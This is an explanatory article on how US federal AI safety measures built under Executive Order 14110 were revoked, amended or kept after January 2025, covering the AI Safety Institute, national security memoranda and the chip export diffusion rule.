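# The Reversal of US Federal AI Safety Measures After January 2025

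## What federal AI safety measures existed in January 2025?

In January 2025 the United States had no general artificial intelligence (AI) safety statute. Nearly all of its federal AI safety measures came from the executive branch, and most were less than fifteen months old. President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) on 30 October 2023, and federal agencies had used it to create reporting requirements for AI developers, testing guidance, and rules for the government's own use of AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. His administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute, cut staff and turned policy toward competitiveness. In 2026 it partly resumed testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

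Revoking one order did not undo everything agencies had done under it. How long a measure could last after Biden left office depended a good deal on its legal form.

### The legal instruments

An executive order is a written, numbered instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that a valid order has the force of law and relies on powers that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated by statute. An order lets the president act quickly, without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or for an agency to write a regulation, and it can take effect before it is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

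The next president can act just as fast. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Each of the next three presidents reversed his predecessor's order within six weeks of taking office: Bill Clinton in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001, and Barack Obama in January 2009.

A president also cannot use an executive order to spend more money than Congress has appropriated, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Some orders fail to achieve their purpose. Obama signed one in his first week in office as a step toward closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open in 2024.

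The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. Its director can issue memoranda that bind those agencies. A later director can replace a memorandum, and the main delay is drafting the new one. Where Congress has required OMB to act, however, the director can change the instructions but must still address the subject. For example, a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, requires the yearly inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI.

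A national security memorandum is a presidential directive on defense, intelligence and related matters. A later president can withdraw it as quickly as an executive order. But it is a separate document, so it remains in effect when an executive order is revoked, even if that order led to its drafting.

Agency rules (regulations) are slower to make and slower to undo. An agency can make rules only under a power Congress has given it, and it usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and then publish a final version with reasons. Repealing a final rule normally requires the same steps, which can take months or years, and opponents can then sue. Congress and the courts can also overturn a rule. A proposed rule binds nobody, and the agency can abandon it without going through the repeal process.

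In July 2023 the White House announced a first set of voluntary commitments on AI safety and security from leading American companies, which could withdraw at any time. By the end of that year 15 companies had made the commitments, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Biden's order built on these commitments and instructed the State Department to encourage allied governments to support similar ones, but it did not make them legally binding.

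A statute is the hardest of these to make and to remove. Congress passes it, the president normally signs it, and after that only Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down. Writing an existing body or duty into a statute is called codification, and a president cannot abolish a codified body by order.

### Executive Order 14110

The full text of EO 14110 is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It opens with eight principles, which cover:

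- the safety and security of AI systems
- innovation and competition
- support for workers
- equity and civil rights
- consumer protection
- privacy and civil liberties
- the government's own use of AI
- American leadership abroad

Safety as AI safety researchers use the word was therefore one part of a much larger program. But the order's heaviest duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined to include systems that could help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, run powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

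Most of the text is a list of assignments, each typically naming an official, a deadline counted in days from 30 October 2023, a product such as a report or guideline, and the other officials to consult. Some assignments came in stages. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to work AI risk guidance into the safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days from the completion of those guidelines to coordinate steps toward making them mandatory. If the department used all of its time, the second deadline fell in late December 2024, about four weeks before the inauguration.

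*By the Numbers* (2023), a line-by-line review of the order by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies with lead responsibility for at least one of them. The offices around the president were responsible for 25 requirements and the Department of Commerce for 24. The largest single topic was hiring AI talent into government, with 21 requirements. Safety standards and evaluations, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together accounted for 23.

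Of the order's 150 requirements, 108 had a fixed deadline, and 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. In the section on safety, 90 percent of requirements had a fixed deadline. In November 2023, the Stanford researchers suggested that the deadlines may have been tight because agencies already had much of the work under way, or because the administration wanted to get as much as possible done before Biden's term ended, since a new president could revoke the order.

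The order also had built-in limits. It defined "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which Biden could only "encourage" to act. All of the work depended on congressional appropriations, and the order's final section gave nobody a right to sue the government for failing to carry it out.

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the order's first year, "more than one hundred in all". This is consistent with Stanford's count of a little over 100 deadlines in that year. If the claim refers to those deadlines, it covers about two thirds of the order's requirements. The rest were 42 requirements with no fixed date, many of them open-ended duties, and a handful with later deadlines.

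Outsiders could check only part of this. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* compared the administration's earlier claims with public evidence. The researchers could confirm 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House called complete at 90 days, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. Some of the unconfirmed tasks may still have been done, since some assignments were reports to the president or a cabinet secretary, and agencies varied in how much they published. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it selected. Those 13 concerned management and hiring, however, so the finding is weak evidence about the safety work. The agencies clearly did a great deal quickly, but the claim of a perfect record rests mainly on the administration's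 own statements.

Revoking EO 14110 also did not cancel the guidelines and final rules that agencies had already issued under it. On 23 January 2025, three days after the revocation, Trump signed EO 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). Section 5 ordered his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under EO 14110. That review would have been unnecessary if the revocation had already cancelled them.

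### The founding of the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), housed in the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the part of this structure that dealt most directly with frontier models. Accounts differ on whether EO 14110 created it or Commerce announced it separately, on its own legal footing. Its prospects in January 2025 depended on which account is right, because a body that exists only under an executive order loses its legal basis when the order is revoked.

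EO 14110 never mentions an AI Safety Institute. The order is explicit when it creates other bodies. Section 12 establishes a White House AI Council, and section 4.3 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose similar name may have caused some of the confusion. The order assigns the tasks on standards and testing to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, without creating a new institute.

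Two days after the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute through NIST, "at the direction of President Biden", to lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. The announcement coincided with the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris attended. Two law firms described it at the time as separate from the order. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates it to 1 November 2023, and Husch Blackwell's *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency* states that Biden gave the direction two days after he issued the order.

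The order gave the institute much of its work but did not create it. Commerce said from the start that the institute would support the department's duties under the order. A year later, the department listed the institute among its achievements in carrying out the order, along with an AI safety consortium of about 280 members.

The other half of the claim, that the institute had "its own legal footing", is overstated. Commerce's founding announcement cites no statute. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code, notes that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added section 278h-1 to the title that contains NIST's governing law. Commerce could perhaps have cited that section as authority for the institute's work, but general authority for NIST to work on AI would not be the same as a law requiring this institute to exist.

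The institute had received presidential backing more than once. When Raimondo published its strategy at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* again traced the institute to Biden's direction. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, which the White House called the institute's "formal charter". The memorandum made the institute the center of the government's testing of advanced models. It gave the institute a second presidential basis, separate from EO 14110, though a later president could withdraw it too.

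Revoking EO 14110 therefore removed the source of many of the AI Safety Institute's tasks but could not abolish the institute. No statute fixed its name or purpose, so the new president and his Commerce Secretary could rename it or give it a different mission without Congress, and they could decide whether to keep it.

### Measures in force on 19 January 2025

On the last full day of Biden's term the main measures were these, most of which the White House had listed the previous October.

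| Measure | Legal instrument | What it took to end it |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 | Executive order | A new executive order |
| Reports to Commerce from developers of the most powerful models | Defense Production Act powers, used on the instruction of EO 14110; a rule for quarterly reports was only a proposal | A new order or a Commerce decision |
| Safeguards for agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) and purchase of AI (M-24-18) | OMB memoranda | Replacement memoranda |
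| National security memorandum on AI | National security memorandum | A new presidential directive |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce decision at the president's direction, with the national security memorandum as charter | A decision by the president or the Commerce Secretary |
| Testing of new models from two developers before public release | Voluntary agreements with the institute | Withdrawal by either side |
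| Safety commitments by 16 companies | Voluntary promises | A company's own choice |
| NIST guidance on the risks of generative AI | Voluntary guidance | Withdrawal by NIST |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | White House science office framework, with a condition on federal research funding | A revised framework |
| AI Safety and Security Board | Advisory committee under the Homeland Security Act, set up on the instruction of EO 14110 | A decision by the Secretary of Homeland Security |
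| Transparency requirements for algorithms in certified health software | Final agency rule | New rulemaking, Congress or a court |
| Yearly inventories of agencies' AI uses | Statute (Advancing American AI Act) | An act of Congress |

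## How much of Trump's first-term AI policy had Biden kept?

The presidency had also changed party in January 2021, but federal AI policy changed little. Biden revoked several of Trump's orders on federal regulation on his first day but left Trump's two executive orders on AI in force. Parts of EO 14110 built on the second of them.

### The two orders

The Trump administration's Executive Order 13859 (2019) was mainly about research and competitiveness. It directed agencies that fund research to prioritize AI in their budgets and give outside researchers more access to federal data and computing power. It gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal work on technical standards. The order also called for more training in AI skills and for an action plan, which could be classified, to protect the American lead from foreign rivals.

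Section 6 emphasized restraint in regulation. It gave OMB 180 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI regulation, including ways to reduce barriers to AI use while protecting civil liberties, privacy and security. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review those powers and send OMB their plans. OMB issued the memorandum, M-21-06, in November 2020. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) lists the memorandum's ten principles, which include risk assessment, safety and security, and fairness and non-discrimination.

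Trump signed the second order, *Executive Order 13960* (2020), on 3 December 2020, 48 days before he left office. It set nine principles for the government's own use of AI. Agencies had to use AI lawfully and look for uses whose benefits significantly outweighed the risks. Their systems had to be accurate, secure against manipulation, and understandable to experts and users. Agencies also had to document and monitor their systems, disclose information about them, be accountable for their safeguards, and be able to switch off any system that did not perform as intended.

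The order's main tool for applying these principles was the inventory:

1. The Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior technology officials from across the government, had 60 days to set a format.
2. Each agency then had 180 days to list its current and planned uses of AI, and had to repeat the exercise every year.
3. Within 120 days of finishing the list, the agency had to publish it as far as practicable. In the same period it had to plan how to fix or retire any system that broke the principles.

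The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research projects, and AI built into ordinary products such as word processors. Neither order placed any duty on companies developing AI for the market.

### Which duties had a law behind them?

Congress put some of this into law, always as part of a much larger bill. Trump signed the AI in Government Act of 2020 on 27 December 2020 as part of a government-wide spending act. It requires OMB to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, and to update it every two years for ten years. The guidance must include best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory bias.

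The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021, according to CounselStack, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It covered research and coordination and provided for a national advisory committee and a task force on shared computing and data for researchers. The Biden administration set up the task force in 2021 (Vanian, 2022, *U.S. supremacy in A.I. may hinge on these proposed policies*). The Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Challenges* describes the few federal AI laws of this period as covering basic study and coordination rather than explicit regulation.

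In December 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act inside another defense bill, which Biden signed. The act made the yearly inventories a statutory duty. Section 7224 also directs OMB to consider the principles of Trump's EO 13960 when it writes the guidance that the 2020 act requires, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code.

| Duty | Executive order | Statute |
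|---|---|---|
| Make AI a priority in research budgets | EO 13859 | None for the budget instruction; the National AI Initiative Act covers research coordination |
| Memorandum on regulating AI, and agency plans to follow it | EO 13859 | None |
| Nine principles for government use | EO 13960 | Advancing American AI Act, but OMB need only consider them |
| Yearly inventories of AI uses | EO 13960 | Advancing American AI Act |
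| Plans to fix or retire systems that break the principles | EO 13960 | None |
| Guidance on buying and using AI | EO 13960 asked only for a roadmap | AI in Government Act |
| AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration | None | AI in Government Act |
| A federal job category for AI work | None | AI in Government Act |

A duty to "consider" the principles protected them only weakly, since OMB could consider them and then write something else. By the end of 2022, a president could no longer end the inventories by executive order but could still withdraw the principles agencies were supposed to check their systems against.

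### How Biden's administration used the orders

Biden's officials had to do nearly all the work on EO 13960, because only its shortest deadlines expired before he took office. The Chief Information Officers Council issued its instructions for the inventories in October 2021, about eight months late, and asked agencies to publish by March 2022.

EO 14110 treated Trump's EO 13960 as still in force. Section 10.1 (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023) directed OMB to require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, whose duties would include those that section 8(c) of EO 13960 had given to a "responsible official". It also directed OMB to issue annual instructions for the inventories under the Advancing American AI Act, ask agencies to report more on how they managed risk, and update or replace the guidance issued under Trump's order. OMB's 2024 memorandum on agency use of AI, M-24-10,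 was based on the two statutes as well as EO 14110.

Agencies' responses to the recommendations in GAO's December 2023 audit, which GAO tracks on a web page, show a similar pattern. The Department of Education accepted one recommendation on the understanding that it meant "EO 13960 as amended by EO 14110". OMB argued that Biden's order had superseded its duty to publish a roadmap under Trump's order, and GAO concluded in July 2024 that Biden's order satisfied that duty. In 2024, the last year of Biden's term, the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior told GAO that by December they would complete their plans under M-21-06, which Trump had ordered in 2019 and which had been due in May 2021.

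Research policy had been continuous for even longer. The Obama administration issued the national plan for AI research in October 2016, and the first Trump administration updated it in June 2019, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Strategies to Improve the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. Biden's White House updated it again in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), which AGORA preserves.

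### How much did agencies actually do?

By late 2022, agencies had not carried out every requirement still in force. Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence on 45 requirements in the two orders and the AI in Government Act. They could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27 percent. Agencies had failed to carry out 16 percent, and the researchers could not determine the status of the other 58 percent.

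The share of requirements confirmed as implemented was 39 percent for EO 13859, 13 percent for EO 13960 and 17 percent for the act. The published table swaps the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented", as the accompanying text makes clear. The act had four requirements with deadlines, and agencies missed all four deadlines, including the one for OMB's guidance on buying and using AI, due by October 2021. The General Services Administration did set up its Center of Excellence.

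Only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan on AI regulation had done so. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and four regulatory actions it was planning. The Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate aircraft and car safety, had not published a plan.

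It is harder to say how many agencies ignored the inventory requirement. The Stanford team found no inventory for 168 of 220 agencies, but many of those may have had no AI to report, and the instructions did not say whether such agencies had to file. The 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using AI are a better test, and 23 of them had no inventory. Published inventories were also incomplete. Customs and Border Protection has a public website about its facial recognition system for travelers, but its department's inventory omitted the system.

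These figures probably overstate the failure, because the researchers could see only what agencies had made public. Several agencies also published inventories after the first version of the study came out in December 2022. GAO, which could interview officials and ask for internal documents, reported a year later on 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of the 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Compliance had improved by then, but outsiders still could not rely on the inventories to learn what AI the government was using.

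Some of the delay came from the White House. OMB's memorandum on regulation, M-21-06, was due in August 2019 but appeared on 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the election. The White House science office never told agencies which of them the memorandum covered. GAO recommended that the office circulate a list of those agencies, but the office disagreed, and by July 2024 GAO had heard of no progress.

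Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020. They also leave open the possibility that agencies put less effort into orders from a president near the end of his term because those orders might not last. The low figure for EO 13960 fits that explanation, but the missed deadlines under the AI in Government Act do not, because no new president could revoke that law.

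White House attention seems to have mattered more than whether a requirement came from a statute or an executive order. OMB's guidance on buying and using AI was already about two years late under the 2020 act when EO 14110 set a new deadline of 150 days. OMB met that deadline in March 2024, and GAO judged that the guidance covered most of what the act required. The law had not changed in the meantime, but the comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made AI much more prominent and given agencies more reason to act.

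### Was AI policy bipartisan until 2023?

The claim is largely true for research funding, technical standards and the government's own use of AI. Democrats held the House and Republicans the Senate when Congress passed the two acts of 2020, so neither party could have passed them alone. Biden's officials kept Trump's orders in force, and they also wrote and later extended the inventory instructions.

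The voting record is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the three acts was a small part of a bill that funded the government or authorized its defense programs, and a member who voted for the bill may have had no view on AI. The parties' priorities also differed before Biden signed EO 14110 in 2023. In October 2022 his White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, non-binding guidance that gave much more weight to discrimination and civil rights than Trump's orders had. This was a difference of emphasis, since the AI in Government Act and M-21-06 had both addressed discrimination.

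The continuity was partly due to AI's low political salience: many members of Congress wanted to act on AI, but the parties were not yet fighting over it. Omaar (2022), in *U.S. AI Policy Report Card*, counted 130 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2021, against one in 2015. Very few became law, and those that did dealt mostly with research, coordination and the government's internal management.

Weak enforcement made it even easier to leave the orders in place. An agency that never published its plan under EO 13859 faced no evident penalty, and neither order gave anyone a right to sue, nor did EO 14110 after them. Few people have reason to campaign for the repeal of an order that agencies can ignore with so little consequence. The evidence does not show precisely how much each of the three explanations mattered. Most likely, the two administrations did agree on a narrow set of undemanding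 measures, and nobody had much to gain by testing how far the agreement went.

Trump's first-term orders did not address whether the government should oversee the companies building the most capable models, which was the most important question for AI safety. Biden's EO 14110 addressed it by requiring those companies to report to the Commerce Department. The continuity from Trump to Biden in 2021 was therefore a poor guide to how the next president would treat that part of Biden's policy.

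## What did the Biden administration do in its last months to make its AI policy last?

Between October 2024 and 20 January 2025, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, a rule on the export of AI chips, and two executive orders, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity. During the same months, companies and advocacy groups tried unsuccessfully to persuade Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law. When Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day, he left all four documents in place. By late November 2026, his administration had withdrawn three of them and amended the fourth, though it kept pursuing some of their aims.

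Biden's officials had been working toward the October memorandum for a year before the election of 5 November 2024. The chip rule and the two orders appeared in January 2025, days before the handover, which left almost all the work of carrying them out to officials who would answer to Trump. It is less clear how much of their content dates from after the election. The memorandum had already directed the White House to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, and the chip rule revised an existing authorization for foreign data centers, so neither subject was new.

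Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later described this as deliberate groundwork. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that his team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they left office and that the next team would have to address. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, discusses why a lead in computing power gives the United States time rather than safety. On this view, the lead disappears unless the country also builds energy capacity, enforces its controls and gets its own agencies to use AI well. The last-minute documents cover much the same ground. Both interviews took place after Buchanan left office, so they are partly a defense of his record.

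### The national security memorandum

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election. Section 4.8 of EO 14110 had required the memorandum (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, opening paragraph). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, presented it as the government's first strategy for using AI's power and managing its risks in national security. In *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw counted more than 80 tasks that the memorandum required of agencies.

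For AI safety the most important part was section 3.3, which divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies:

- The AI Safety Institute became developers' main point of contact for voluntary testing. It had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things.
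- The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to assist cyberattacks.
- The Department of Energy had 120 days to seek a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks.
- Any agency that tested AI systems had to share its results with the institute within 30 days. The institute had to report its findings to the president within 270 days, and at least once a year after that.

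The 120-day deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, a month after the inauguration, and the institute's first report was due in July, so meeting them would depend on Trump's appointees.

A new president could legally revoke NSM-25, but its content gave it some political protection. Unlike EO 14110, which had reporting requirements, it placed no duties on companies. National security policy also tends to change less between administrations, and much of the memorandum concerned competition with foreign powers. For these reasons Shaw, writing shortly before the inauguration, thought the testing provisions might survive. He expected Trump to cut the provisions on bias and discrimination first, but warned that the new administration might find it easier to repeal the whole document than to remove parts of it.

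Trump left NSM-25 formally in place for more than sixteen months. On 5 June 2026 he signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Shaw pointed out that a president can also informally tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum, so agencies may not have fully followed NSM-25 while it was in place.

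The Trump White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with the text of NSM-25, which set up a working group on buying AI for defense and intelligence. The group was to promote competition and access to a wide range of systems. The criticism may instead refer to what agencies did in practice.

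NSPM-11 keeps much of the older agenda. It requires AI systems used in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It orders standardized testing methods within 120 days, more computing power for national security agencies, and partnerships with companies to protect their models from theft. Its newest requirement is that no vendor be able to disable or substantially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

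In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments. Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees "more continuity than change" in policy for national security agencies, particularly in the principle that human commanders remain responsible for how they use AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out that principle. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that the Biden framework sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body, while the new memorandum moves it into the national security agencies.

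Nguyen's contrast needs qualifying, because the two kinds of testing have different purposes. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute tested models for dangers to the public, usually before release. The memorandum expressly left other agencies to judge whether a model was fit for their own national security work. NSPM-11 deals mainly with that second task. It doesn't mention NIST and isn't addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. So when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, the institute's successor lost the document that Biden's White House had called the institute's formal charter and had no role under the new one.

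The new memorandum also drops most of the language on human rights and on building international rules for AI. It does forbid unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect those rights.

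### The attempt to write the AI Safety Institute into law

The campaign for a law to protect the AI Safety Institute began well before the election. On 29 July 2024, more than 45 organizations, companies and universities asked congressional committee leaders to authorize the institute, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, led the effort. Amazon signed the two groups' earlier letter, which is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

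A second letter, in October, asked Congress to give the AI Safety Institute money as well as legal authority, this time with a deadline of the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* reports more than 60 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had agreed to let the institute test their models. Companies rarely lobby to make permanent a body that examines their products, but this one had no power to compel them, and the letter appealed to commercial interests as much as to safety. The Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) warned that without its own institute the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules" for AI.

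EO 14110 had not created the institute, so repealing the order would not dismantle it, though some supporters also argued that it would. A new president could still choose to close the institute.

By the time of the October letter, committees in both chambers had approved bipartisan bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. The House bill called for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", so even before Trump took office, some of the institute's supporters in Congress were willing to drop the word "safety" from its name. Most objections came from conservative lawmakers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed diversity provisions in the Senate bill.

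Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber, and both expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Supporters probably needed to attach the text to a larger bill, which is how Congress had passed the AI in Government Act, the National AI Initiative Act and the Advancing American AI Act. The annual defense authorization that Congress passed in December 2024 did not include the institute.

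There was no floor vote, so the reasons for the failure are partly inferred. Cruz objected to parts of the Senate bill, and the sponsors could perhaps have negotiated over them. The election was probably a bigger obstacle. Republicans knew from November that they would soon control the White House and both chambers, so they had little reason to spend the last weeks of the session making one of Biden's institutions permanent. Supporters therefore had their best chance before the election, when neither party knew which president would inherit the institute.

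Federal agencies had missed deadlines set by the AI in Government Act, so even a statute would not have ensured that the institute did its work.

### The diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, had the strongest legal form of the four documents. Commerce issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual advance proposal and is opened to public comment only afterward. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it was published.

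The rule set out which countries could buy advanced AI chips and how many, and Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes three tiers. Low-risk destinations, mostly close American allies, could buy chips largely without restriction. China and other countries under an arms embargo could buy practically none. Every other country could buy up to a limit. The rule also imposed the first American export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. These controls covered only the most advanced models, and only if their developers had not published the weights.

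A buyer in a middle-tier country could import up to the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, without a license, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Companies that had not passed a security review could together bring up to 50,000 into a country. A company that had passed one could obtain up to 320,000.

Nvidia and Oracle opposed the rule and warned that it would push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers. An Oracle executive complained that it put Israel and Yemen in the same tier, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to withdraw it.

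Biden's officials had given exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, and until January 2026 for some provisions. That left Trump's Commerce Department almost four months to decide what to do before anyone had to comply. On 13 May, the department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

Rescinding a rule normally requires another rule, which Commerce did not issue for eighteen months. In the meantime, the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations but had no practical effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May 2026, examines whether Commerce could set the rule aside by press release. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures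 to reject it. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step toward a decision.

GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but treated the refusal to enforce as a separate act. Commerce had not asked for comments on the refusal or called it a draft, and the refusal suspended licensing duties for every company the rule covered. GAO concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. GAO's decision had little visible effect. When Commerce formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

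Commerce had trouble agreeing on a replacement. In early 2026 it drafted a tiered licensing system, based this time on the size of the purchase. For the largest clusters of chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. When reporters compared the draft to the diffusion rule, Commerce called the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and denied that it was coming back. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that in March the draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system.

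The rule that finally replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. Exporters instead need a license to supply chips to any data center that gives companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. With exceptions, they also need a license to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

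Some of this is stricter than Biden's version. The remote access threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. The diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that much in a low-volume order without a license, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm also doubts that Commerce has clear authority to regulate remote access, since Congress has not passed a bill that would grant it. Trump's officials, like Biden's, used an interim final rule, so a later administration could replace it the same way.

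### The two January orders

On 14 January 2025 Biden signed EO 14141, which was meant to get AI data centers built on federal land under conditions that included clean energy. The Trump administration also wanted more data centers but objected to the conditions. Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through EO 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The new order offered loans, grants and tax incentives to large projects, including data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and told agencies to shorten environmental reviews.

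EO 14144, also from January 2025, was a broad cybersecurity order that covered AI among many other subjects. Trump amended it on 6 June 2025 through EO 14306 (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). The amendment kept substantial parts of Biden's order, including provisions on the security of software suppliers, federal systems and federal communications, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump White House issues executive order on cybersecurity*. It removed measures on digital identity verification, as well as a software accounting process that the White House described, in ExecutiveGov's report, as putting "compliance checklists over genuine security investments".

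### Which form of protection worked?

The legal form of these documents does not explain what happened to them. Trump revoked EO 14141 but amended EO 14144, though both were executive orders from the same month. The diffusion rule was the hardest of the four to repeal, and it stayed on the books for 22 months, longer than the other two documents that Trump's administration withdrew, but exporters never had to follow it. Making a rule hard to repeal is useful only if the government enforces it or someone else has a reason to make the government do so. The companies most directly affected were exporters, and many of them were glad the rule went unenforced.

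An earlier compliance date might have helped a little, since companies would have adjusted their contracts and Trump's officials would have had to undo a working system. They could still have stopped enforcing it. A new administration could also stop taking part in agreements with companies and foreign governments. A statute would have been the most likely to last, but Congress never passed one.

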